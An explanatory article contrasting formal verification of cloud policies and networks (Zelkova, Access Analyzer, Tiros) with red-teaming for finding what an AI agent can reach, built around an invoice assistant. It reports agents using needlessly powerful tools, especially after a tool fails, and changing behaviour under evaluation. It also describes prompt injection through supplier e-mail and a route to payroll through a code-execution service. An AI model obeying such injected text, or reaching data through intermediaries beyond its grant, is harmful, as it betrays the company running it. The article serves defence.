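# Formally verifying what an AI agent can reach versus discovering it by red-teaming

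## What does it mean to ask what an agent can reach?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. An agent can reply with text, as a chatbot does, but it can also open files, send messages, run code and call other services. Companies now connect agents to their mail, databases and payment systems. Anyone who runs an agent needs to know what it could read, change or contact if it misbehaved or an attacker took control of it. Security engineers can compute this from the configuration, the settings that fix who may do what and which machines may connect, or they can attack the running agent and record what it reaches.

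### The parts of an agent

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes agents as systems that make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. The model receives text and produces text, which can include a request to use a *tool*, a function such as "read this file" or "send this message". The surrounding software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the task ends. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also counts outside data sources, memory and planning workflows among an agent's parts. These matter here mostly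 because they bring text to the model, and some of that text may come from strangers.

To act on a company's systems, a tool has to present *credentials*: a password, key or token that shows which identity is making the request. On a cloud platform that identity is usually a *role*, which has its own permissions and which a person, program or agent can take on. A *policy* is a machine-readable set of rules for who may take which action on which resource, and under which conditions. *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, distinguishes several identities behind a single agent: the agent's entry in the company directory, the role its software runs under, the temporary credentials for a particular call and, where the agent acts for somebody, the user. The company can grant or withhold access at each of these, so an auditor who reads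 one policy sees only some of the rules that determine what the agent can reach.

The remaining part is the agent's *network position*, meaning where in the network its software runs and which connections are open from there. A database password is useless without a connection to the database. Policies can also refer to the network directly. On AWS, a condition can restrict a permission to requests from an approved private network, or to certain regions or hours. AWS points out that such conditions limit the contexts in which the stated permissions apply without changing the permissions themselves.

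### An invoice assistant

Take an assistant that handles invoices for a company and runs in the company's cloud account. It has the following connections. (A bucket is a named container for files in cloud storage.)

| Connection | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Mail | The assistant reads e-mail from suppliers and sends e-mail |
| Storage | The assistant's role may read the invoice bucket |
| Code-execution service | The assistant submits a program; the service runs it under the service's own role and returns the output |
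| Network | One permitted destination: a package server, from which programs download software libraries |

The assistant must never reach the payroll bucket or the open internet. Both requirements are *invariants*, statements that must hold in every state of the system. For example, "this assistant never reads a payroll file" must be true even when the inbox contains a hostile message. Reaching the open internet here means making a network connection to any outside machine other than the package server. This excludes e-mail to suppliers, which leaves the company through a tool the assistant is supposed to use, so damage done by e-mail is a separate problem.

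Cloud providers sell code-execution services like this one. The code interpreter that AWS offers to agent builders runs under a role that determines which cloud resources the submitted code can access. The customer chooses whether the interpreter runs in a sandbox with limited outside access, with access to the public internet, or with a connection to the customer's private network.

Asking whether the assistant can reach the payroll bucket could mean asking whether it is allowed to open the bucket directly, whether it can get at the contents through another system, or whether it ever does so in practice. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and the answers can differ.

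### Permission and authority

Suppose the code service's role can read every bucket in the account, perhaps because another team set it up for general data analysis. The assistant's own role can read only invoices, and an auditor who checked that role would find nothing wrong. But the assistant can submit a program that opens a payroll file, and the service will run it under the service's own role and return the output.

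Mark Miller's *Robust Composition* (2006) distinguishes between a program's *permission*, the actions it may perform on things it can access directly, and its *authority*, the effects it can cause either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. In Miller's example, a program called Alice has permission to write to a computer's password file, while a program called Bob does not but may send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever text Bob requests to the file, Bob has authority to write to it, with Alice acting as Bob's proxy. If Alice ignores Bob's requests, Bob lacks that authority, even though the permissions are the same.

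So authority depends on both the arrangement of permissions and the behaviour of the programs in between. In the invoice example, the assistant is Bob and the code service is Alice. The service runs any program it receives, so the assistant can use it to do almost anything the service's own permissions allow. If the company had installed a service that only added up columns of figures in the invoice bucket, the assistant would have had no way to reach payroll, even with the service's role and permissions unchanged. A route that leads to a resource through one or more intermediate services or roles is a *transitive path*.

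The path can start before the assistant, with someone who has no account at the company. A supplier, for example, can write to the assistant, and language models sometimes follow instructions in the material they read. *Prompt injection* is text placed in such material to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. If it works, the supplier can act through the assistant. Security people call a trusted program that an outsider misuses this way a confused deputy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contract repositories. An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow can modify contracts and approve payments.

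*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the two words in nearly the same senses and adds two distinctions. First, an agent's tool list shows what it can invoke, not what its owner has authorized. Second, access to a document need not include authority to send it anywhere, so reading it, having an outside service process it, and delivering it to a recipient each need a separate decision.

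A list of a program's current permissions is trivial to produce, but Miller considers it an unsafe basis for decisions because it misses indirect access. The right thing to ask for is the exact authority the program will eventually have, but computing this is intractable because it depends on what every program along the way will do. Miller's solution is to compute a larger set that contains all of that eventual authority. If "Bob can write to the password file" is not in the set computed for Bob, then Bob will not be able to write to the file.

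Two such larger sets are available. One comes from the arrangement of permissions alone. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, describe the procedure as a matter of graph reachability: draw every program and resource as a point and every permission as an arrow, then follow the arrows. This treats every program as hostile, as if each would do anything its permissions allow for anyone who asked. It is easy and safe, but it condemns many arrangements that are in fact harmless. A smaller set comes from taking into account how some of the programs behave, for instance that the adding-up service only adds up. Neither calculation can promise that Bob will get access. What a conservative bound gives, in Miller's phrase, is a reliable "no" or "maybe". (Miller's thesis defined these ideas informally; Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, restated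 them in a small formal programming language.)

An agent's *reach set* is everything it could read, change or contact, directly or through other systems, if its model could output anything. This is authority in Miller's sense, assuming the model is hostile. The definition treats the mail system, the code service and the package server as ordinary software whose behaviour an engineer can inspect.

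The clause "whatever its model outputs" applies even to a model that behaves well nearly all the time, because existing methods cannot trace data through a model. Programmers have long been able to trace whether data from one point in a program can get to another, but only by reading source code. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) explains that this fails at a call to a language model, where no source code describes the step from input to output. The paper proposes 25 labels for the ways a piece of input can influence the output. The reach set instead assumes that any input could lead to any output. This is less precise, but the answer does not depend on anyone's opinion of the model.

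### What the agent does in practice

An agent's behaviour covers much less than its reach set and is far less stable. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents use more power than a task needs. They built 544 simulated scenarios, each with three tools that had modest privileges and three that had excessive ones, and checked that every tool could complete the task alone. They also made the modest tools fail occasionally, with connection errors and similar faults, to see whether the agent would try another modest tool or use a powerful one.

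Across eleven models, the share of scenarios in which the agent used a needlessly powerful tool ranged from under 10% (GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GLM-5) to 64.9% (Qwen3-8B, a small open model). Agents did this more often after a tool failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one modest tool and in 35 after trying two.

In a follow-up, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and added each tool's privilege level to its description. Needless use of powerful tools fell by as much as 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. On most models, the labels mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the agent had tried the standard ones. Combining the labels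 with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. The agents had the same tools in every condition, so the labels changed what they did without changing their reach sets.

This is why a record of normal operation is weak evidence about reach. Zhou and Zhang observe that an ordinary run can leave excessive access unused, so the excess never appears in the logs. The invoice assistant might work for a year without submitting a program that touches payroll. AWS recommends using records of what an agent has actually accessed to generate tighter policies. This is sensible, but how well it works depends on future tasks resembling past ones. Booth and colleagues pose as an open question how to set the least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions it will need.

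### Two methods with opposite errors

*Static reachability analysis* computes a reach set from configuration, without running the agent or sending any traffic. A program collects the policies, roles and network rules, translates them into a model (such as a set of logical formulas), and checks whether any permitted sequence of steps leads to the forbidden resource. *Red-teaming* means running the agent against deliberate attacks and recording what it does. For the invoice assistant, a red team would send hostile supplier e-mails and watch for a payroll file in the output or a connection to an outside machine. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend such exercises to find loopholes and unintended behaviour, along with sandbox tests before the agent goes into production.

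When static analysis finds that an invariant fails, it can produce a *counterexample*, a concrete request or sequence of steps that breaks the invariant. For payroll, the counterexample might be that the assistant calls the code service, which reads a payroll file under its own role and returns the contents. Network tools produce similar output. AWS's *What is Reachability Analyzer?* describes one that lists each hop on the path when one machine can reach another, and identifies the blocking component when it can't.

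An analysis is *sound* if it misses no violation within its model, though it may report some that cannot happen. If the modelled policies leave any route from the assistant to payroll, a sound analysis will report one. Analyses usually achieve soundness by *over-approximation*, which means computing a reach set at least as large as the true one. For example, an analysis might assume the assistant can reach every bucket that the code service's role may read, even though the service's software refuses to open some of them.

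Checking reachability from configuration alone can produce false alarms. One question on AWS's user forum is titled *AWS Reachability Analyzer says this path works but in reality it fails*. A reply explains that the tool checks that a route exists and that no firewall rule blocks it, but a real connection also needs a program listening at the far end. AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* confirms that the tool sends no packets to check for one.

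A sound "unreachable" result is much stronger. It covers every e-mail a supplier or anyone else could write as a supplier e-mail, and every output the model could produce, including outputs no tester would think of. The result would still hold if the company replaced the model, as long as the configuration stayed the same.

But it holds only within the analyst's model of the system. AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026), on a related tool, states that the analysis considers only the network as the configuration describes it. Tools for analysing ordinary programs have a similar gap. The manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness* reports that every realistic whole-program analysis tool its authors know of makes some unsound choices on purpose, because handling every language feature faithfully would make the tool too slow or too imprecise to use. The gap may well be smaller for cloud configuration,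 since policy languages are smaller than programming languages, but it is still worth asking what any proof's model leaves out.

Red-teaming errs the other way, by missing things the agent can reach. If one hostile e-mail gets a payroll file out of the assistant, payroll is reachable, whatever a formal model implies, because the attack ran through the real policies and services, including any undocumented behaviour. An attack on a test copy proves something only about the copy, which is a reason to keep the copy faithful. If the e-mail fails, that shows very little, because a different wording might have worked, or the same wording on a second run. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can respond differently to identical prompts and may also change their behaviour during an evaluation. Testers can draw statistical conclusions from repeated failures, but only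 about the kinds of attack they tried.

Smaragdakis (2016), a researcher in program analysis, notes that the word "sound" itself flips between the two traditions. A sound static analysis catches all bugs, while a sound dynamic analysis, one that watches a running program, warns only of true ones. In symbols, let *O* be everything the assistant reached under attack, *T* its true reach set and *C* the set that a sound analysis computed. Then

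*O* ⊆ *T* ⊆ *C*

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. If payroll is in *O*, it is in *T*. If payroll is not in *C*, it is not in *T*. If payroll is in *C* and not in *O*, the matter is open: either the analysis has raised a false alarm or the testers have not yet found the way in. The left-hand relation requires that the testers attacked the system the company actually runs, and the right-hand one that the model leaves out nothing relevant.

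The assistant's package server shows how the right-hand relation can fail. Suppose the analyst models the server as an end point that only hands out files stored on it, and proves that the assistant has no path to the open internet. If the real server fetches missing packages from outside on request, it is a proxy in Miller's sense and the true reach set extends past it, so the proof holds for the model but not for the company's network. A red team could expose the mistake with a single request that got through, but a hundred failed requests would not show whether the server was safe or the testers had asked for the wrong things.

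## How does a solver prove what a policy allows?

An auditor who tests the invoice assistant's role by sending requests and noting which ones AWS refuses can't try them all. There are 10¹² possible AWS account numbers and 2¹²⁸ possible IPv6 internet addresses, and a request can combine any of these with any file name. The auditor can instead translate the policy into a logical formula that is true of exactly the requests the policy allows, and give the formula to an *SMT solver* (short for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that decides whether some choice of values makes a formula over strings, numbers and bit patterns true.

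AWS does this with a tool called Zelkova. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works.

### From policy to formula

A request to AWS has a principal *p* (who is asking, such as the assistant's role), an action *a* (such as `getObject`, which reads a file) and a resource *r* (such as a file). It also includes context, such as the network address it came from.

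A policy is a list of statements, each of which either allows or denies something. AWS refuses every request by default. An allow statement overrides the default, a deny statement overrides any allow statement, and the order of the statements makes no difference. So a policy grants a request when some allow statement matches it and no deny statement does:

*Policy* = (*Allow*₁ ∨ *Allow*₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(*Deny*₁ ∨ *Deny*₂ ∨ …)

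Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Each statement is in turn a formula about the request:

*Statement* = (*p* is a listed principal) ∧ (*a* is a listed action) ∧ (*r* is a listed resource) ∧ (every condition holds)

A condition compares one item of a request's context with a list of values. Normally the item must be present and match one of the values. Some operators require a match only if the item is present, so a request that omits it satisfies the condition.

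Most of the difficulty comes from wildcards. In a policy, `*` stands for any run of characters and `?` for exactly one. Zelkova turns simple patterns into tests on how a string begins, what it contains and how it ends. For example, `cs2*/Exam*` becomes "begins with `cs2` and contains `/Exam`". The string `abc` begins with `ab` and ends with `bc`, but it doesn't match `ab*bc` because the two parts overlap, so Zelkova excludes it explicitly. These tests are not enough for patterns with more than two stars. For `a*b*c*d`, checking that the string contains a `b` and a `c` would also accept strings where the `c` comes first. Zelkova handles these patterns with regular expressions, a more general notation for sets of strings. AWS wrote its own extension of Z3, a widely used solver, to support them.

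Address ranges are easier. An IPv4 address is 32 bits long, and the range 11.22.33.0/24 fixes the first 24 bits and leaves the other eight free. Zelkova blanks out the free bits and compares the rest with the fixed value. A solver can then prove that 11.22.33.0/24 lies entirely inside 11.22.0.0/16 without listing any addresses.

### The permissiveness test

Zelkova's central operation compares two policies. Let *A* be the policy under examination and *B* a bound, meaning a second policy that allows everything the owner is willing to accept. *A* is no more permissive than *B* if every request that *A* allows is also one that *B* allows. To check this, the solver looks for an exception, a request that satisfies

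*A* ∧ ¬*B*

If such a request exists, its principal, action, resource and context form a counterexample. If none exists, the bound holds for every possible request. The solver can establish this without trying requests one at a time. Suppose *A* requires the file name to begin with `invoices/`, and ¬*B* requires it to begin with something else. These requirements contradict each other, so no file name can satisfy both.

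Backes and colleagues illustrate the test with a university course that keeps its exam and the answers in a storage folder called `cs240/`.

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Students may read `Exam.pdf`; teaching assistants may read `Exam.pdf` and `Answer.pdf` | Anyone may read anything in `cs240/` |
| Deny | Nothing | Students may not read `Answer.pdf` |

Since every statement concerns the action `getObject`, the formulas can leave it out (and shorten the file names):

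*X* = (*p* = students ∧ *r* = Exam) ∨ (*p* = assistants ∧ (*r* = Exam ∨ *r* = Answer))

*Y* = (*r* begins with `cs240/`) ∧ ¬(*p* = students ∧ *r* = Answer)

X is no more permissive than Y if no request satisfies X and fails Y. A request fails Y only if it is for something outside `cs240/` or is a student's request for the answers, and X allows neither. So *X* ∧ ¬*Y* has no solution, and the test passes.

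It fails in the other direction. Y allows a student to read a class roster stored in the same folder, which X does not. Y also allows anyone who is not a student, including a stranger, to read `Answer.pdf`, because the deny statement applies only to students.

The same error is easy to make with the invoice assistant. Suppose the company's buckets include `finance-invoices` and `finance-payroll`, and the role's policy lists only the first. The company then adds `finance-invoices-archive`, and an engineer replaces the list with the pattern `finance-*`. For the bound, take a policy that allows everything except reading payroll files. Then

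*A* = (*p* = assistant) ∧ (*a* = `getObject`) ∧ (*r* begins with `finance-`)

¬*B* = (*a* = `getObject`) ∧ (*r* begins with `finance-payroll/`)

Both can be true together, for instance when the assistant reads `finance-payroll/march.csv`. The solver picks any string that fits, so the file may not exist. This is an advantage because the test also covers files that the payroll department has not yet uploaded.

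In 2018, Zelkova reported only whether one policy was less permissive than another, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable. Showing users the concrete request behind the result was planned as future work. Customers have since become able to run the test directly. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) announced checks that compare a changed policy with its previous version before the change goes live. Other AWS checks test whether a policy grants a specified kind of access or public access.

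### Speed, and what happens when time runs out

Wildcards make these questions very hard in theory. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and no known method is fast in every case.

Most real policies are much easier. Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds each, including the time to read the policies and build the formulas. Zelkova runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. In 2018, services called it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. By 2022, AWS was running a billion solver queries a day, up from about a thousand five years earlier.

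When no solver finishes in time, Zelkova returns "unknown", and safety then depends on how the calling service handles that result. The safeguard that blocks public access to buckets in Amazon's storage service treats a timeout as if the bucket were public. That is the sound choice, but it can lock legitimate users out of a bucket whose policy hasn't changed. It also makes solvers hard to upgrade. AWS found that a newer solver solved some queries its predecessor could not but timed out on others the old one had handled, so it kept both.

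A counterexample is easy to check by running the request through the policy. The answer "no such request exists" is harder to check, and security claims depend on it. A bug in the solver could make that answer wrong. Some solvers can write out a proof for a separate program to check, which is partly why AWS adopted the newer solver.

### Listing who has access

The permissiveness test requires someone to write down a bound, and most cloud customers have neither the time nor the training to do so. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, by Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, therefore replaces the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?". Its tool produces a short list of *findings*, such as "anyone on network *a*", and the customer decides whether each is acceptable. AWS launched the tool in December 2019 as IAM Access Analyzer, where IAM (identity and access management)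 is AWS's permission system.

The method works on groups of requests. In the paper's example, a policy allows requests from networks *a* and *b*, and also requests from organisation 2. It then denies requests from network *b* unless they come from organisation 1. The policy mentions only two networks and two organisations, so every other network behaves alike, as does every other organisation. That leaves nine kinds of request:

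| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Any other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network *a* | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Network *b* | allowed | denied | denied |
| Any other network | denied | allowed | denied |

*Stratified abstraction* starts from the broadest description, "any network, any organisation", and narrows it only when necessary. Listing the five allowed cells would also be correct, but clumsy, and the table would become enormous if the policy had more fields. At each step, the tool uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows some request that fits the current description but none of the narrower ones. For the broadest description, that means a request from an unlisted network and an unlisted organisation. The policy denies those requests, so the tool moves on to descriptions that fix one field.

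"Network *a*, any organisation" passes because the policy allows requests from network *a* even when the organisation is unlisted. "Organisation 2, any network" passes for a similar reason. "Network *b*" and "organisation 1" fail on their own. The only remaining combination that the accepted findings don't cover is network *b* with organisation 1, which the policy allows. This takes six questions instead of nine and produces three findings: network *a*; organisation 2; and network *b* together with organisation 1.

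The findings cover every request the policy allows, so a customer who accepts all of them can accept the policy. They are a slight over-approximation because they also cover requests by organisation 2 from network *b*, which the policy does not allow. Excluding those requests would have required a finding with an exception, and the designers preferred short positive statements for the reader's sake.

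Backes, Berrueco and colleagues tried the method on 165 of the more complicated policies from a random sample of 1,387 in real use. Each finding took less than 430 milliseconds, except for one policy, which took 2.3 seconds. For 64% of the policies, the list of findings was at most a fifth as long as the list of all possible findings.

### Access from inside the company

At first, Access Analyzer reported only access by outsiders. The customer chooses a "zone of trust", either one account or an organisation of accounts, and the tool reports any resource that a policy shares beyond it. According to AWS, this external analysis now covers storage buckets, roles, encryption keys, message queues, stored secrets and about ten other kinds of resource. It doesn't use access logs, so it reports access whether or not anyone has used it. In the rare cases where the tool can't determine whether a policy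 statement gives an outsider access, it reports a finding anyway. It does not currently report access by AWS's own services.

None of this would help with the invoice assistant, because its role and the payroll bucket both belong to the company. An external analysis would report nothing, even with the pattern `finance-*` in place.

In June 2025, AWS closed part of this gap with an analysis of access from within an organisation (AWS, 2025). The customer selects critical resources, and the tool lists every user and role that can access them. AWS documents some practical limits. The tool handles storage buckets, one type of database table and database snapshots, but not encryption keys or secrets. It can monitor a whole bucket but not a folder within one, so a company that kept payroll and invoices in the same bucket could not monitor payroll alone. It rescans once a day and doesn't work for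 organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles.

Internal analysis is also logically harder, because several policies decide each request. The role has a policy, the bucket may have another, and the organisation may impose limits on both. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, show why running Zelkova on each policy and combining the answers isn't enough. In their example, a role called Ace in account 111 requests to read from a bucket in account 222.

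| Bucket's policy | Ace's policy | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Grants access to account 111 | Grants nothing | Deny |
| Grants nothing | Grants access to the bucket | Deny |
| Grants access to account 111 | Grants access to the bucket | Allow |

In the last row, the bucket's owner trusts account 111 as a whole, and that account's administrator has passed the access on to Ace. But the bucket's policy doesn't mention Ace, so a check of that policy alone returns "no" for Ace in every row. An analyst who required a "yes" from both policies would conclude that Ace has no access, and would be wrong. The correct formula looks at the bucket's policy twice, once with Ace as the principal and once with the account:

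(Ace's policy allows Ace) ∧ (bucket's policy allows Ace ∨ bucket's policy allows account 111)

Their analyser builds such formulas for all the kinds of policy AWS uses. Its proofs are useful only if the formulas agree with the software that grants and refuses requests. Barnett and colleagues compared the formulas with that software on about 1,500 combinations of policies and found that they agreed every time. A third program, which the team wrote from AWS's public documentation, got two unusual cases wrong, and AWS corrected the documentation. The comparison is strong evidence that the formulas match the software, but it doesn't prove this, and it assumed that Zelkova's interpretation of each individual policy was correct.

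AWS has also applied formal methods to the authorization engine itself, which handles a billion requests a second. *Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* (2025) describes a four-year project to rebuild the engine, using formal verification to ensure that changes do only what their developers intend.

### Does policy checking need a solver?

In *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, Kaushik (2022) argued that formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". He presented a simplified version of Zelkova that he had helped to build from the 2018 paper. He still encouraged companies to adopt such tools, but to be realistic about what they gain.

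AWS's figures partly support him. Of the 1,387 policies in the random sample, all but 165 were so simple that fewer than ten findings were possible. A careful person could check most of those by eye. In the 2018 measurements, whenever the solver proved that no counterexample existed, the proof came from the simple string constraints. The special solver for complicated patterns never finished one of those proofs first.

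The usual alternative to a solver is a checker that searches policies for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard in the list of principals. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues call such checks helpful but unsound, because they don't fully take into account what the policy language means. In their best example, two policies for a message queue both let anyone send a message on the condition that it comes from a particular source. The first uses the ordinary comparison, which rejects a request with no stated source. The second adds a prefix to the operator, which weakens the comparison so that it accepts such a request, and anybody can write to the queue. A checker that looks for "open to everyone, with no condition" would approve both policies, whereas Zelkova flags the second.

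Neither of the two papers on Zelkova and Access Analyzer reports how many real policies a pattern checker would misjudge, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The example does show that a checker has to follow the meaning of the policy language, including its odd operators and how allow and deny interact. A program could do that without an SMT solver if the policies were simple enough, but using a solver takes only modest effort. Kaushik's version used one, and so did a verifier that the software company Stedi built for itself.

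*How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes how Stedi set out to show that none of its employees could read customers' data. The team started from a published paper and an off-the-shelf solver, Z3, and wrote a program that compares each role with a test policy *T* describing the access in question. A role is "allowed" if it can do everything in *T*, "prohibited" if it can do nothing in *T*, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For one test, *T* was reading and writing files in any bucket. The team expected three allowed roles and no inconclusive ones, but the program found an inconclusive role that could read every bucket without being able to write.

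It was also rougher than Zelkova. On a thousand artificial policies, it answered 90% of questions within 265 milliseconds, but some took more than ten seconds. It ignored conditions, which errs on the safe side for allow statements because a role appears to have more access than it does, but is dangerous for deny statements because the tool treats a denial that applies only in some circumstances as absolute. The tool also left out policies attached to resources, so it could not detect when a bucket's own policy let in an outside role.

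### What a proof about one policy leaves out

Kaushik's other warning, that a verification is only as strong as its specification, is harder to address with better tools. After the test fails, the engineer who wrote `finance-*` narrows the pattern to `finance-in*`, which still covers both invoice buckets. The solver proves that the role can no longer read payroll. But the new pattern also matches `finance-insurance`, a bucket full of employees' medical claims, so the assistant can read those too. The proof is correct, but the bound didn't mention insurance. A bound that allowed only the two invoice buckets would have caught the mistake, though it would need updating whenever the assistant's job changes.

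Other bounds have similar weaknesses. Comparing a new policy with the old one can show that access has not grown, but not whether the old policy was too generous. Stedi's test combined reading and writing, so a role that could read everything came out as "inconclusive"; a separate test for reading would have returned "allowed". "Public" also needs a definition. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that Zelkova counts a policy as public if, among other things, it allows access from more than a certain number of network addresses, a threshold that someone at AWS had to choose.

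The second omission would remain even with a perfect bound. Each of these formulas describes a single request, but the invoice assistant needs two requests, made under different roles, to reach payroll through the code-execution service. The solver will therefore correctly prove that the assistant's role can't read payroll. An internal access analysis of the payroll bucket would be more useful because it would list the code service's role, but an auditor would still have to know that the assistant can use that role through the service.

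Stedi faced a version of this problem, because an employee might take on one role, use it to take on another, and eventually reach one with access to customer data. Jeon and colleagues avoided searching through such chains by copying the organisation's policies into each customer's account and examining the roles there. In general, though, somebody has to follow the chain from role to role.

A policy's conditions can also rely on facts that the policy doesn't contain. If a policy allows payroll access only from the company's private network, a solver can prove that every permitted request comes from that network. But it can't prove from the policy whether an outsider, or a program that the assistant has submitted, can send traffic from inside the network, because that depends on routes and firewall rules.

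## How does a tool prove which network paths are open?

A network's settings control whether a *packet*, a small unit of data with an address on it, can travel from one place to another. Those settings affect both whether outsiders can get traffic into the company's private network and whether the invoice assistant can reach the open internet.

On AWS, customers build networks from software versions of ordinary networking equipment. They divide each network into *subnets*, which are blocks of addresses. Each subnet has a *route table*, which matches destination addresses to the next stop. An *internet gateway* connects the network to the internet, and firewall rules apply both at the edge of each subnet and at each machine. A packet arrives only if every component along its route lets it through.

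*Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes, Bayless and colleagues, 2019) describes Tiros, the tool that AWS built to find such routes by logic.

### Specification, snapshot and query

Tiros combines three things into one formula. The *specification*, which is the same for every customer, describes how each kind of component behaves, such as the order in which a firewall applies its rules. The *snapshot* lists one customer's machines, subnets, routes and firewall rules at a given moment. The *query* is the question, such as whether anyone on the internet can log in to one of the machines. A solver then works out the answer.

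The team wrote the specification three times, for three solvers with different strengths. The version for Vampire, a general theorem prover, was too slow. The other two solvers work in quite different ways.

### Following a chain of machines

The first version uses Datalog, a language made up of facts and if-then rules. The snapshot supplies the facts, such as "machine 1234 is in the web subnet". The specification supplies more than 240 rules. Two of them deal with SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote machine. Someone who has logged in to one machine may be able to log in to another from there, so the rules define "tunnelling" in terms of itself:

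canSshTunnel(*x*, *y*) ← canSsh(*x*, *y*)

canSshTunnel(*x*, *y*) ← canSshTunnel(*x*, *z*) ∧ canSshTunnel(*z*, *y*)

Here ← means "if". Suppose the snapshot allows logins only from machine *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c*. The first rule gives a tunnel from *a* to *b* and one from *b* to *c*. The second rule joins them into a tunnel from *a* to *c*. Another round produces nothing new, so the solver stops. It always stops eventually, because a finite network has a finite number of machine pairs.

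Anything the solver has not derived by then is false. For instance, there is no tunnel from *c* to *a* through a chain of any length. Miller and Shapiro described the same procedure of drawing arrows and following them, except that Tiros has to calculate whether each arrow exists from routes and firewall rules.

### One packet with unknown contents

The second version, for an SMT solver called MonoSAT, describes a single packet and leaves its contents open. Tiros represents the packet's header by five numbers:

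| Field | Length | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 8 bits | The kind of traffic (6 is TCP, which carries most web traffic and logins) |
| Source address | 32 bits | The sender |
| Destination address | 32 bits | The recipient |
| Source port | 16 bits | The connection's number at the sender's end |
| Destination port | 16 bits | The service wanted (22 for SSH, 443 for secure web traffic) |

That makes 104 bits, or about 2 × 10³¹ possible headers. The network becomes a graph in which each component is a point and each step a packet might take is an arrow, or *edge*. The header determines which edges are open. For a machine with the address 10.0.0.5, two of the constraints are

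(source ≠ 10.0.0.5) ⇒ the edge from the machine to its subnet is closed

(destination ≠ 10.0.0.5) ⇒ the edge from the subnet to the machine is closed

where ⇒ means "implies". So the machine can't send packets under a false address or receive packets meant for others.

To check whether anyone on the internet can log in to a machine, Tiros fixes the protocol at 6 and the destination port at 22. It then uses MonoSAT to search for values of the other header fields that allow a path from the internet to any machine. If the solver finds some, the header and the path together are a counterexample. If the constraints contradict each other, no packet of this kind can get through.

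Some components rewrite the packet's header on the way. For example, a NAT gateway lets machines without public addresses use the internet by replacing the sender's address with its own. One set of five numbers can't describe the packet both before and after this change, so Tiros makes a second copy of the graph with a second header, as Bayless, Backes and colleagues explain in *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*. The packet enters the NAT gateway in the first copy and leaves it in the second. Tiros adds as many copies as the query needs.

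### The invoice assistant's network

The same method works by hand on a small network. Suppose the assistant's programs run on a machine at 10.0.1.10 (the "code machine").

 The package server's address is 10.0.2.20, in a different subnet of the same private network. (The example leaves out the code machine's private connection to storage.)

The code machine's firewall lets it open connections only to the package server, on port 443, and its subnet's route table has no route out of the company. The package server may open connections to any address on port 443. It also has a public address and a route to the internet gateway, so that it can receive updates. These settings produce five edges:

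| Edge | Open only if |
|---|---|
| 1. Code machine → its subnet | source is 10.0.1.10, destination is 10.0.2.20, port is 443 |
| 2. Code machine's subnet → internet gateway | never, because there is no route |
| 3. Code machine's subnet → package server | destination is 10.0.2.20 |
| 4. Package server → its subnet | source is 10.0.2.20, port is 443 |
| 5. Package server's subnet → internet gateway | destination is outside the company |

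The direct path to the internet uses edges 1 and 2, and it is closed because edge 2 is never open. Adding the missing route wouldn't open the path, because edge 1 would still require the private destination 10.0.2.20. According to AWS's *Reachability Analyzer explanation codes*, internet gateways reject outbound packets that have private destinations or come from machines without a public address.

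The route to the package server uses edges 1 and 3, and a packet from 10.0.1.10 to 10.0.2.20 on port 443 meets the conditions on both. The package server's route out uses edges 4 and 5, and a packet from 10.0.2.20 to an outside address such as 203.0.113.7 meets the conditions on those.

To travel from the code machine through the package server to the internet, a single packet would have to satisfy edges 1, 3, 4 and 5. Edge 1 requires the source to be 10.0.1.10 and edge 4 requires it to be 10.0.2.20, so the solver reports that no path exists. It is correct that no packet the assistant's programs send will ever leave the company, but the package server can send a new packet of its own in response to one it has received.

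A chain rule like the one for SSH gives the opposite answer. The code machine can connect to the package server, and the package server can connect to the internet, so by that rule the code machine can reach the internet.

### Stop at the package server or continue?

Both answers come from the same snapshot and are correct for their queries. They differ because the first query stops at the package server and the second continues through it. Which query to use depends on what the server does with a request.

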